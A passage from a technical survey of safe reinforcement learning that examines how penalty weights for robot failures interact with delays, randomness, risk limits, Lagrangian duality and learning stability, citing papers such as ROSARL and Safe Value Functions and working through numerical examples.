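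*Viability of Future Actions* gives the exact condition for an early charge to be harmless. Starting from any viable state, the expected discounted total of the charges must be positive for every unsafe policy and zero for every safe one. The ordinary indicator of failure meets this condition, and so does a signal that also fires in some of the states where failure is already unavoidable. The designer can therefore start with the obvious cases, without knowing the whole boundary of the viable set. But the penalty threshold has to cover the slowest route to failure, so an early charge that misses that route may not lower the penalty needed.

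Another suggestion is to end the attempt on failure. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) does this with four simulated robots, which receive 1 point for every step they stay upright until a fall ends the attempt. As with any alive bonus, a robot that falls loses the points it would have earned later, but discounting shrinks that loss just as it shrinks an explicit penalty.

The survival reward is also the same at every step before the fall, so it does little to indicate that a fall is coming. Li and colleagues combined it with the reward for forward speed when estimating safety, partly because a uniform reward could make their calculation unstable.

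Shortening the delay would require ending the attempt before the fall. Some methods end it at random, with a probability that rises with the size of the violation. Ending it early again requires a way to recognise trouble early, and it works only if the robot would have earned more reward by continuing.

### Learning the warning signs

When a designer cannot say which states make failure unavoidable, the agent can try to learn them from its own failures. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) train a classifier to distinguish state-action pairs in failed attempts from pairs drawn at random from all attempts. They do not label any pair as safe, because it is hard to establish that an action will never lead to failure. The classifier outputs a risk q between 0 and 1, and the agent receives r − λq at every step, where r is the original reward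 and λ is the penalty weight. An attempt also stops as soon as the predicted risk exceeds 0.9.

Their bound on λ still contains the exponential term. They assume that risk rises linearly over a failed attempt. If it starts at zero, it passes 0.9 only after 90 per cent of the steps, and the proof does not count any penalties before that point. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ has to exceed 18 when the attempt lasts 100 steps and 257 when it lasts 500. A smaller value might be enough in practice, since the agent also receives the earlier penalties.

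Another problem is that Zhang and Guo count the length of an attempt from its start, not from the action that made the fall certain. Their algorithm raises λ whenever a failed attempt leads to a higher bound, so a robot that walks well for 900 steps and then trips would push λ above 6,000, even if the trip took a fraction of a second.

The method still did well in their experiments, which compared it with SMBPO on the same four types of robot, with three runs of a million steps each. It did better than SMBPO on Hopper and Humanoid but slightly worse on Ant and Cheetah, where it needed more examples of failure early in training. Both methods clearly outperformed two model-free alternatives.

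*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) reduces the reward for unsafe behaviour as well as penalising the failure. The method keeps the penalty C from Thomas and colleagues and adds a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future failure. Positive rewards shrink as that estimate rises, so a dangerous lunge earns less reward even before the robot falls. In seven simulated robot tasks, the method had considerably fewer violations than six other safety methods, and its returns were higher or competitive.

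But the critic has its own discount factor, γ_safe, so its estimate shrinks with distance from the fall, just as the penalty does. If a fall is certain in k steps, the estimate is γ_safe^k. When Thomas and colleagues tuned the safety critics of the methods they compared with SMBPO, they settled on values of 0.5 or 0.6. At 0.6, the estimate is 0.08 five steps before the fall and 0.006 ten steps before it, which is too small to change much unless its weight is very large. A higher γ_safe carries the signal further back, but then the critic has to predict falls from further away. Honari and colleagues' safety proof also still depends on the longest possible delay, which the designer has to supply.

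With learned warnings, the designer doesn't have to identify the lost states. But the agent has to fail often enough to learn to recognize them, and slow, rare failures provide the fewest examples.

### When there is no longest delay

All these bounds assume that failure comes within some fixed time, and in many smooth models it does not. In an invented example, a robot has crossed the boundary of the viability kernel by a distance d. Whatever it does, that distance grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every s seconds, and the robot fails when it reaches D. Failure then takes s · ln(D/d) seconds, so to make up for the delay the penalty has to grow by a factor of

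exp(s · ln(D/d) / τ) = (D/d)^(s/τ)

Suppose the robot is over the boundary by a thousandth of D. The factor is about 2 if the horizon τ is ten times s, 1,000 if the two are equal, and a million if τ is half of s. The penalty therefore has to rise much less for a far-sighted agent controlling a robot that falls quickly than for a short-sighted agent controlling one that drifts slowly towards failure. In both cases, though, the factor grows without limit as d approaches zero, so no finite penalty can push the values of all unviable states below those of all viable ones, which the existence proof requires.

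A finite penalty may still work in some cases. A robot that has just crossed the boundary may have gained very little by doing so, and a modest penalty could then still make it turn back soon enough. Massiani and colleagues leave the exact conditions for smooth models as an open problem. They suggest approximating the smooth model with a hybrid one for now, which combines continuous motion with sudden changes and can give every fall a finite duration.

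Dividing the state space into a finite grid also restores a maximum delay before failure, but that maximum depends partly on the grid. A finer grid can include states closer to the boundary, from which the robot takes longer to fail. A penalty that is large enough on a coarse grid may therefore be too small on a finer one for the same robot.

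## How random outcomes raise the penalty needed

In the examples so far, a fatal action has always eventually led to failure. On a real robot, the same step may end in a fall on one attempt and a harmless stumble on the next, because the ground is uneven or a foot slips. The agent maximises its expected return, so it weights the penalty by the probability of failing. A penalty large enough to deter a step that always causes a fall may do little to deter one that causes a fall one time in fifty.

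### A fast route and a slow one

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The fast route earns D more points than the slow one before any penalty, but the robot falls with probability q₁ on the fast route and only q₂ on the slow one. Leaving discounting aside, the penalty lowers the expected return by p·q₁ on the fast route and by p·q₂ on the slow one. The robot therefore prefers the slow route only if

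p · (q₁ − q₂) > D, or p > D / (q₁ − q₂)

When the fast route always ends in a fall and the slow one never does, any penalty above D is enough. When falls are random, the penalty has to exceed D divided by the difference between the two routes' risks of falling. If the risks are 60 and 10 per cent, the difference is 0.5 and the penalty has to exceed 2D. If they are 2 and 1 per cent, the difference is 0.01 and the penalty has to exceed 100D. Risks of 52 and 51 per cent also require a penalty above 100D, because only the difference matters.

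A delay between the choice and the fall multiplies the threshold further. With a delay of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the threshold rises from 100D to 273D.

In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) set the penalty for passing through an unsafe region at a multiple of the penalty for an ordinary step. They point out that in a deterministic system, this multiple is the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid the region. With a multiple of 20, the agent will accept up to 20 extra steps. But if outcomes are random and the detour lowers the chance of entering the region by only 10 percentage points, the same agent will accept only 2.

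This makes it hard to tune a weight in one place and rely on it in another. Suppose the gap in risk is 0.5 on a staircase and 0.01 on a gravel path, with the same D in both. At p = 50D, the robot takes the slow route on the stairs and the fast one on the gravel. A designer who wants the slow route in both places has to raise p above 100D, and the robot then gives up as much as D points, anywhere, to remove a single percentage point of risk. On a third stretch, where a detour costs 9D and cuts the risk from 11 to 1 per cent, it will take the detour even if the designer would have accepted the 11 per cent. (A designer who wants the lowest possible risk everywhere does not have this problem, and neither does one who can put a single price on a fall and use it as p.)

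Small gaps are also hard to measure. An engineer would need about 1,200 trials of each route to estimate the difference between a 2 per cent and a 1 per cent risk with a standard error of half the gap. A large enough weight exists in this case, but the engineer may have no good way to find it.

### When there is no smallest gap

With two routes, or any finite number of policies, some finite penalty always makes the least risky one best. A robot that can vary its behaviour continuously may have no such penalty. In an invented example, a robot earns 10 points for each metre per second of speed, and its probability of falling is 0.04 times the square of its speed v. Its expected return is

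10v − p · 0.04v²

which is highest at v = 125/p. At p = 100 the robot walks at 1.25 metres per second with a 6.25 per cent risk. At p = 1,000 it creeps along at 0.125 metres per second with a risk of 0.0625 per cent. Standing still would carry no risk, but no finite penalty makes the robot stand still, because the first small increase in speed adds reward in proportion to v and risk only in proportion to v².

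No suitable weight therefore exists if the designer insists on zero risk, but one does if the designer accepts a very small risk and some loss of speed.

### The Minmax penalty

Nobody can list every pair of routes for a real task, so a general bound needs worst-case values for both the extra reward and the gap in risk. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives such a bound for tasks that end, some of whose endings are unsafe, such as reaching a goal without touching lava. Rewards are not discounted, and the theory considers only policies that are sure to reach an ending.

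Their definition of safety allows for random outcomes. A policy is safe if, from every state, it has the lowest achievable probability of an unsafe ending, which may be well above zero.

The bound depends on two properties of the environment. The *diameter*, N, is the largest expected number of steps to an ending, over all starting states and policies. The *controllability*, κ, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For any two policies, there is a state from which their chances of a safe ending differ most, and κ is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. It is 1 when each choice determines the outcome and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance.

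(Taken literally, this definition gives κ = 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe everywhere, as when two safe paths lead to the same goal. The bound makes sense only if such ties are left out.)

If all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the size of the *Minmax penalty* is

(r_max − r_min) · N / κ

or −r_min, if that is larger. The agent receives the penalty in place of its usual reward when it reaches an unsafe ending.

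This is the two-route formula with the largest possible reward gap and the smallest possible risk gap. If the range of rewards includes zero, every policy's expected total reward before the penalty lies between r_min · N and r_max · N, so a risky policy can exceed a safer one by at most (r_max − r_min) · N. The risky policy's risk is higher by at least κ in some state. Any penalty larger than (r_max − r_min) · N / κ therefore makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the task rewards are within that range.

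### A four-state example

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a *chain-walk* of four states. From the start, one action leads to a middle state one step from the goal, and the other leads straight to the unsafe state. With probability σ the agent slips and moves the opposite way, except in the middle state, where a slip leaves it in place. The agent loses 1 point for each move.

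With no slipping, the route to the goal costs 2 points, so the agent prefers the unsafe state if entering it costs less than 2. The formula gives 2 as well. For other values of σ, one can work out both the formula and the exact threshold by hand:

| Slip probability σ | Controllability κ | Diameter N | Minmax penalty | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.33 |
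| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 2.67 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2 | 100 | 2.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 12.5 | 11 |

The exact threshold is 1 + 1/(1 − σ), the expected cost of going through the middle state. As σ rises to 0.49, the Minmax penalty grows fiftyfold, while the exact threshold rises by less than half.

This is because the agent can slip when it takes either the risky action or the careful one. At σ = 0.4, the gap in risk shrinks from 1 to 0.2, but the risky action's reward advantage also shrinks, from 2 points to 0.53, because the agent often slips onto the longer route. Noise raises the penalty needed only to the extent that it shrinks the gap in risk by a larger proportion than the gap in reward.

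Randomness can also make the careful route slower. At σ = 0.9 the agent usually goes the opposite way to the one it chose, so the two actions have in effect swapped roles, and κ is back up to 0.8. But an agent in the middle state waits there for 10 steps on average, losing a point per step, so a penalty below 11 is too small.

### Is every smaller penalty unsafe?

The 2023 version of *ROSARL* states a second result, that any penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every reward function. The chain-walk is a counterexample, because at σ = 0.25 the Minmax penalty is 4 but the optimal policy is safe with a penalty of 3. The paper's plots also show safe policies near σ = 0.5 with a penalty based on controllability alone, which is half the Minmax penalty there. The proof mistakenly treats a negative difference between two failure probabilities as positive.

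Nor can the result hold for every reward function. If a task pays 1 point for a safe ending and nothing else, the policy with the highest return is already the one most likely to end safely, and it needs no penalty at all. (The satellite rewarded only at its target was a similar case.)

The same group drops the claim in a later poster, also called *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024). They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that produces safe optimal policies regardless of the task rewards, and give only lower and upper bounds for it. They prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large environment. A sufficient penalty exists in these environments, but finding the smallest one may take too much computation, and a penalty that covers every possible reward function will often be far larger than the task requires.

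### Learning the penalty from the agent's own values

A designer would need to evaluate a huge number of policies to compute N and κ, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace them with something the agent is learning anyway. The product r_min · N stands for the worst return available and r_max · N for the best, and the agent's value function already contains estimates of both. At each step the algorithm works as follows:

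- It records the lowest and highest rewards received so far, and the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated for any state it has visited. All four start at zero.
- It sets the penalty to the highest value minus the lowest value, or to −r_min if that is larger.
- If the new state is unsafe, it replaces the reward with this penalty.
- It passes the result to an ordinary learning algorithm, which updates the values and the policy.

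The calculation doesn't divide by κ. This is correct in a deterministic environment, where κ is 1. In a noisy environment, the researchers rely on feedback. Each accidental failure lowers the estimated values of nearby states, which widens the range of values and so raises the penalty for the next failure.

It is worth checking where this feedback stops. Let x be the penalty and V_max the highest value, and suppose that in the worst state the agent fails with probability u and that everything apart from the penalty is worth A. That state's value is A − u·x, so the penalty settles where

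x = V_max − A + u·x, which gives x = (V_max − A) / (1 − u)

If the worst state has a 50 per cent chance of failure, the penalty needed doubles. At 90 per cent, it is ten times as large. If failure is certain (u = 1), the equation has no solution, and the penalty rises again every time the value estimate reaches it.

An unviable state is such a state. A grid with lava has no unviable states as long as the agent can always step away, but a robot that has begun to topple passes through many. The calculation assumes exact, undiscounted values, so in practice slow learning or discounting may limit the growth. Still, a designer using this method on a legged robot would have reason to monitor the size of the penalty during training.

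*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule without the theory of controllability. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values. The paper stresses that the rule works with any learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

### Lava and slippery floors

The first experiments in the 2023 paper used a small grid where an agent had to walk around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. The agent received 1 point at the goal and lost 0.1 per step. With probability 0.25, a random action replaced the one it had chosen. The researchers trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of action values, and averaged the results over 70 runs.

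The first experiments used fixed penalties between 0 and 5. With small penalties the agent learned unsafe policies and its attempts ended early in the lava, while with large ones it learned safe policies but took longer to settle on them. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed reasonably well.

They then let the agent learn its penalty at slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The penalty rose with the slip probability, within a range of roughly 1.25 to 2.75 points. The failure rate also rose, because the agent started next to the lava and no policy could rule out slipping into it. The 2024 poster adds that the agent learned either a short or a long route depending on the noise. Without slipping, walking beside the lava is as safe as keeping away from it, so the longer route has no benefit.

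This supports the basic prediction that more noise requires a larger penalty. But the increase was modest, much closer to the increase in the exact chain-walk thresholds than to the steep rise in the formula.

### A simulated robot among hazards

The larger test was a modified task from Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated environments. A simple robot moves across a plane towards a goal. It senses its distance from the objects around it and has continuous control of its speed and direction. It earns reward for approaching and reaching the goal. In the modified version, touching a hazard ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

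Nangue Tasse and colleagues added their learned penalty to TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. They compared it with plain TRPO and with two methods that treat collisions as a separate cost, both with a cost limit of zero. One of these methods uses a Lagrange multiplier, and the other, constrained policy optimisation, builds the limit into each update. They ran each method ten times, with attempts of up to 1,000 steps.

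With the three comparison methods, the robot earned high returns but kept colliding. Its attempts were short, which suggests that it had learned to collect reward quickly even if it crashed. With the learned penalty, the robot failed far less often and still reached its goals, though its returns were lower.

The result is limited evidence about fixed penalties. Plain TRPO had a fixed penalty of only 1 point, in a task where average returns rose above 10. The experiment shows that this penalty was too small, but it does not compare the learned penalty with a larger fixed one, such as 10 or 20. The theorem also doesn't cover this robot, because with continuous actions two policies can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, which makes controllability zero.

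In another environment, the robot had to get around a single large pillar. Slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 made little difference to failures or returns over five runs, which the researchers attribute to the simple layout. With open space on both sides, a wide detour probably keeps the risk low even if the robot often slips, so the gap in risk between careful and careless routes stays large.

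The theory covers only failures that end the task, and the method did worse when a collision did not end the attempt. In the original version of the Safety Gym task, the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on for the full 1,000 steps. The learned penalty still led to fewer violations than the comparison methods, whose cost limit was now 25, but the robot struggled to earn reward. A single pass through a hazard can take many steps, and the robot received the full penalty at each one.

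It also treats all failures as equally bad and is designed to minimize risk, so the policies are very cautious. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty down for less serious failures but did not test this.

### When every policy carries some risk

In a deterministic system, an oversized penalty does no harm in theory. But when every policy carries some risk of failure, the penalty lowers every policy's expected return, and raising p increasingly favours the policy that fails least often, even if it fails only slightly less often than the others and achieves nothing.

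Consider an invented robot that delivers parcels across a windy yard and has three options:

| Behaviour | Reward | Probability of falling |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at normal speed | 100 | 2% |
| Walk slowly | 80 | 1% |
| Stand still until time runs out | 0 | 0.9% |

The robot walks at normal speed when p is below 2,000 and slowly when p is between 2,000 and 80,000. Above 80,000, it stands still and gives up the delivery to lower its risk from 1 to 0.9 per cent.

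Under the definition of safety in *ROSARL*, standing still is the only safe policy here, and any penalty large enough to guarantee safety will produce it. Better training would only make the agent learn it sooner. The designer presumably wanted the slow walk, which a penalty can produce if it is neither too small nor too large.

Tasks without an end are harder still. If a robot walks forever and has a tiny chance of falling at each step, it will eventually fall with probability 1. This is true whether its gait makes it fall once in 10,000 steps on average or once in 1,000, so a one-off penalty without discounting reduces the expected return of both gaits equally. Discounting restores a difference because the robot tends to fall later with the safer gait. At γ = 0.99, the discounted risk is about 0.010 for the safer gait and 0.091 for the other.

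Researchers in automated planning have met the same difficulty with *dead ends*, states from which the goal cannot be reached. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) considers problems in which no policy is certain to avoid them, and gives an example of how a finite penalty can fail. Suppose the penalty for a dead end is 100 points, and an agent has one action left that could reach the goal. The action adds a penalty of 1.01 points and reaches the goal one time in 100, but otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected penalty for trying it is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01 points, slightly more than the penalty for the dead end alone. An agent that could enter a dead end immediately would therefore do so rather than try for the goal.

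An infinite penalty does not help, because every policy then has an infinite expected cost and the policies cannot be compared by cost. The paper instead drops the single score and ranks policies first by their probability of reaching the goal, then by their average cost on the attempts that succeed. *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, by Fan, Zhang and colleagues, uses a similar order for learning agents. Its method, MaxSafe, first minimises the probability of an unsafe outcome and then maximises return among the safest policies.

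For the robot in the yard, standing still ranks first under MaxSafe's objective because it has the lowest risk of a fall. But the slow walk ranks first by probability of reaching the goal, because a robot that stands still can't deliver anything.

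## Why a penalty weight cannot reliably set an allowed level of risk

The robot in the windy yard could not avoid all risk, and its designer might accept a 1 per cent chance of a fall if the parcels arrive. Such a designer wants the highest return available at or below a stated level of risk. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) expresses this directly, by keeping the return and the risk as separate totals:

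maximise G, subject to ρ ≤ η

G is the expected return, ρ is the probability of failure (or another expected cost), and η is the limit on ρ. When η = 0, this is the constrained task from the existence proof, which a large enough penalty can solve. When η is above zero, there may be no penalty weight that solves the task.

### Three policies and a 5 per cent limit

Suppose a robot has three policies, and its designer allows a 5 per cent risk of failure:

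| Policy | Return | Probability of failure | Score with penalty p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Moderate | 4 | 5% | 4 − 0.05p |
| Reckless | 10 | 10% | 10 − 0.10p |

Of these three, the moderate policy has the highest return within the limit. It scores at least as well as the cautious policy only if p is at most 40, and at least as well as the reckless policy only if p is at least 120, so no weight makes it optimal. The reckless policy is optimal when p is below 80, and the cautious policy is optimal when p is above 80. At p = 80, both score 2 and the moderate policy scores 0.

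On a graph of return against risk, the straight line from the cautious policy to the reckless one passes through a return of 6 at 5 per cent risk. The moderate policy lies below that line, so no penalty weight can select it. If the moderate policy earned 7 instead of 4, any p between 60 and 100 would select it. Whether a suitable weight exists therefore depends on how good the other two policies are, which a designer rarely knows before training.

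### Mixing the two extremes

The robot could also toss a coin before each attempt, following the cautious policy on heads and the reckless one on tails. Its average return would be 6 and its average risk 5 per cent, so it would meet the limit and earn 2 points more than the moderate policy. If the designer allows random choices, this mixture is the solution to the constrained problem.

CMDPs often have randomized solutions because deterministic policies may offer only certain levels of risk, and the limit usually falls between two of them. Mixing a policy below the limit with one above it can bring the overall risk up to the limit. Mixing is never necessary in a problem without a constraint, because there is always a deterministic optimal policy.

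No penalty weight makes the mixture the unique best policy either. At p = 80, the cautious policy, the reckless policy and every mixture of the two score exactly 2. At any other weight, either the cautious or the reckless policy scores highest.

Whether a designer would want the mixture depends on the purpose of the limit. If a fall means a repair bill and the robot makes thousands of deliveries, only the long-run rate matters, and the mixture is better than the moderate policy. If the limit is meant to protect passers-by on every attempt, the mixture breaks it on half of all attempts, when they face a 10 per cent risk. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) calls randomisation "too hard to sell" in many applications, including autonomous driving, because it makes decisions hard to explain and account for. But forbidding randomisation makes the problem computationally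 harder. The post also shows that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard.

Other designers want a limit to hold on every run, not just on average. *Saute RL* (2022) does this by adding the remaining safety budget to the state, so that the agent's actions can depend on how much is left. This suits quantities that build up gradually, such as time spent in a hazardous area. A fall happens all at once, so allowing no falls on any run is the same as setting the risk limit to zero.

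### A weight at which every policy scores the same

Massiani and colleagues give a minimal example of the tie. An agent in a safe state can stay there and earn nothing, or take an action that earns 1 point and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, the limit on discounted risk is 0.01, and θ is the probability of taking the fatal action. The discounted risk is 0.1·θ, so the best policy within the limit has θ = 0.1.

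The penalty arrives one step after the reward, so discounting reduces it to a tenth. The penalised score is

0.1 · θ · (1 − 0.1p)

With p below 10, the optimal agent always takes the fatal action. With p above 10, it never does. At p = 10 the bracket is zero, and every value of θ gives a score of zero, from always safe to always failing. (The calculation counts only the agent's first choice. If the agent can choose again at every later step, the best θ falls to about 0.09, but the tie remains.)

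The penalised score does not include the limit of 0.01. If a designer relaxed the limit to 0.05, they would want a θ of 0.5 instead of 0.1, but the critical weight would still be 10, with the same tie.

### What a zero duality gap guarantees

This seems to conflict with a well-known theorem. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that one can solve a constrained problem exactly through its penalised version. The theorem concerns the *Lagrangian*

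L = G − λ(ρ − η)

where λ is a penalty weight. For any fixed λ, maximising L is the same as maximising the penalised return, because λη is a constant. The highest value of L is also an upper bound on the constrained return, since a policy within the limit never loses points from the second term.

For the three policies and a 5 per cent limit, the bound is 8 at λ = 40, 6 at λ = 80, and 8 at λ = 120. The lowest bound, 6, equals the return of the coin-tossing mixture. The *duality gap*, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the best return within the limit, is zero here. If the designer forbids randomisation, the best return within the limit is 4, and the gap is 2.

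Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is always zero if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits. They describe each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. For any two policies, some third policy has the average of their shares, and therefore the average of their returns and risks. The curve of best achievable return against risk therefore never falls below a straight line joining two of its points.

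The theorem guarantees that the best weight gives the right *return*, but an agent trained with that weight may still learn the wrong *policy*. The solution to the constrained problem is optimal at that weight, but many other policies may be too, including ones that break the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses at random, every strategy wins equally often, so knowing the opponent's best strategy does not tell a player what to do. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise proves that, under suitable conditions, each efficient policy is *an* optimal solution for some set of weights, but other policies may be equally good at those weights.

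The gap may no longer be zero if the designer doesn't know the dynamics exactly. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with a gap above zero, in which the limit must hold for the worst case in a range of possible dynamics. A robot that must stay within its limit on any floor it might encounter faces this kind of problem.

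### A task that no weighted sum can specify

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a task without any failures. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

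Suppose a designer replaces the requirements with rewards of 1 point for each step at the base, λ₁ at the first site and λ₂ at the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is the most it can. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays forever at the site with that weight. If both equal 1, every place gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal. No choice of weights makes the agent divide its time equally.

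A deterministic agent with a memory could do it, by repeating the sequence base, first site, first site, base, second site, second site. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues provide such a memory by adding the weights to the state:

- During training, the algorithm presents the agent with many combinations of state and weights, and calculates the reward from those weights. Any standard method can then learn a single policy that takes the current weights as an input.
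- After training, the weights keep changing. At regular intervals, the weight for a site rises if the agent has spent too little time there and falls if it has spent more than it needs to.

Each weight therefore measures how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. When the shortfall is large enough, the agent switches to a policy that reduces it. A proof shows that, under standard assumptions, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, and that the return comes close to the best possible if the weights change in small steps. In a larger test, an agent in a two-dimensional space had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, respectively. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

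The guarantee covers only the long-run average. In the three-policy example, the robot would be reckless whenever the weight was below 80 and cautious whenever it was above. Roughly, after a fall it would be cautious until enough safe deliveries had brought the weight back down, and then become reckless again. It would meet the 5 per cent limit over time without ever following a policy with a 5 per cent risk.

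### How closely fixed weights hit a limit in practice

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10. On four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, the weight they selected for each task gave average costs of 3.9, 8.5, 11.4 and 11.9. The two overshoots are smaller than the variation between runs, but the 6-point undershoot is not. On that task, driving in circles, raising the limit to 25 and selecting a new weight gave a cost of only 4.8. This result is consistent with an optimal policy that jumps past intermediate levels of risk, but a gap between the tested weights could also explain it. A simple rule that adjusts the weight during training gave costs of 9.6 and 19.9 for the same two limits.

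Finding suitable penalty weights is much harder when there are several limits. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time. All seven penalty weights they tried met that requirement, and many also gave good performance on the main task. They then added a second requirement, to stay off forbidden terrain 99 per cent of the time. Only 2 of the 49 combinations of weights met both requirements and still performed well. When they added a third requirement, not to run out of energy, none of the 343 combinations succeeded. This doesn't prove that no suitable combination exists, since a finer search or longer training might have found one. But each combination took 3 million steps of training, so the search can require a lot of computation.

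The learning algorithm can also exaggerate a jump. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards almost completely avoided lava even at the smallest non-zero weight tested, 0.01. When the algorithm scored each reward separately before applying the weights, and a second penalty was active, the agent entered lava more often at weights up to 0.5. The near-complete avoidance was therefore partly due to the training method.

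### The argument for stating the limit

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that, in deep learning generally, fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement must be met.

First, the penalised problem may have a different solution from the constrained one. Their example is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.5, the solution is x ≈ 0.52. If we instead minimise cos(x) + c·sin(x), any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which is much stricter than necessary. At c = 1 the two extremes tie. As with the moderate policy, no penalty weight selects x ≈ 0.52, because averaging the results at the two extremes would be better than using any single x within the limit.

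Second, even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. In one experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and it took seven full training runs to find a weight that came within one percentage point of this target. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. Of the 20 weights they tried, spread across six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest gave at most 54 per cent and the six largest gave 75 per cent or more. They acknowledge that a suitable weight may exist in between and that a finer search might find it. When the weight adjusted during training, 15 of 20 settings for the speed of adjustment reached the target. Accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed weight that came closest.

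Their third argument is about accountability, and it would apply even if tuning took no effort. Other people can check a stated limit and see when a team changes it. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. For example, a team could let a classifier become slightly less fair to gain accuracy, then report only the accuracy.

The first argument needs some adjustment when the risk limit is above zero. Because a policy can randomise, the usual problem is that good and bad policies score equally, rather than that no weight can reach the solution. If the designer requires a deterministic policy, the argument applies unchanged.

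### The case for keeping the penalty

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences rather than requirements, are simple to use with standard training methods, and often give adequate results. Constrained methods can oscillate or diverge, and may need extra settings to prevent this. On the cosine example, the simplest method with an adjustable weight does not converge, so the researchers damped its updates.

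A fixed penalty can also guarantee that risk stays below a limit if a zero-risk policy exists. In the three-policy example, the optimal policy must score at least 2, because the cautious policy does, and no policy earns more than 10. Its average penalty is therefore at most 8 points, so its risk is at most 8/p. Any p of 160 or more keeps the risk within 5 per cent. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of this kind for agents that keep track of their accumulated cost. The bound does not guarantee that the agent will use the risk it is allowed. At p = 160 the robot chooses the cautious policy and earns 2 points, although it could have earned 6 within the limit.

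The designer can instead penalise only the excess over the limit. Suppose the three-policy robot loses p · (risk − 0.05) only when its overall risk is above 5 per cent. Any p above 80 then makes the coin-tossing mixture optimal, and if the robot can't randomise, any p above 120 makes the moderate policy optimal. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism because the limit is part of the formula. But the overall risk is a property of the whole policy, so the designer has to estimate it and can't simply subtract a constant when the robot falls. *CSPO* (2026) adds that a finite weight gives exactly the same solution as the constraint only for certain penalties with a sharp corner at the limit. Smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, generally need an infinite weight.

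A limit of exactly zero does not need such a workaround. Massiani and colleagues explain that it applies to each trajectory separately, so the designer could enforce it by removing every action that leaves the viability kernel. The remaining problem is unconstrained and has a deterministic solution, with no allowance to divide between safe and unsafe behaviour. A large enough penalty has the same effect as removing those actions. The accountability problem remains, because a team can still lower the weight below the threshold without announcing that it has relaxed the requirement.

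## Why large penalties disrupt learning

*Safe Value Functions* proves that in a deterministic system, optimal behaviour is safe for every penalty weight above the threshold p*. An engineer who cannot calculate p* might therefore choose a weight of a million. But Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient weight to work best in practice, because an arbitrarily large one may cause poor exploration and numerical problems. The proof covers only the optimal policy. A learning algorithm still has to find that policy from a limited number of attempts, usually with a neural network, and a large penalty can make the search fail.

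### The noise from a rare penalty

Many algorithms run the current policy several times and then shift it towards the actions that led to higher returns. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) analyses how a rare accident affects those returns. Suppose an attempt has probability q of ending in an accident, which gives a return of −p, and otherwise gives a return between −1 and 1. The accident lowers the average return by about q·p, but the variance of the return is roughly q·p². Multiplying p by 10 therefore multiplies its effect on the average by 10 and the variance by 100.

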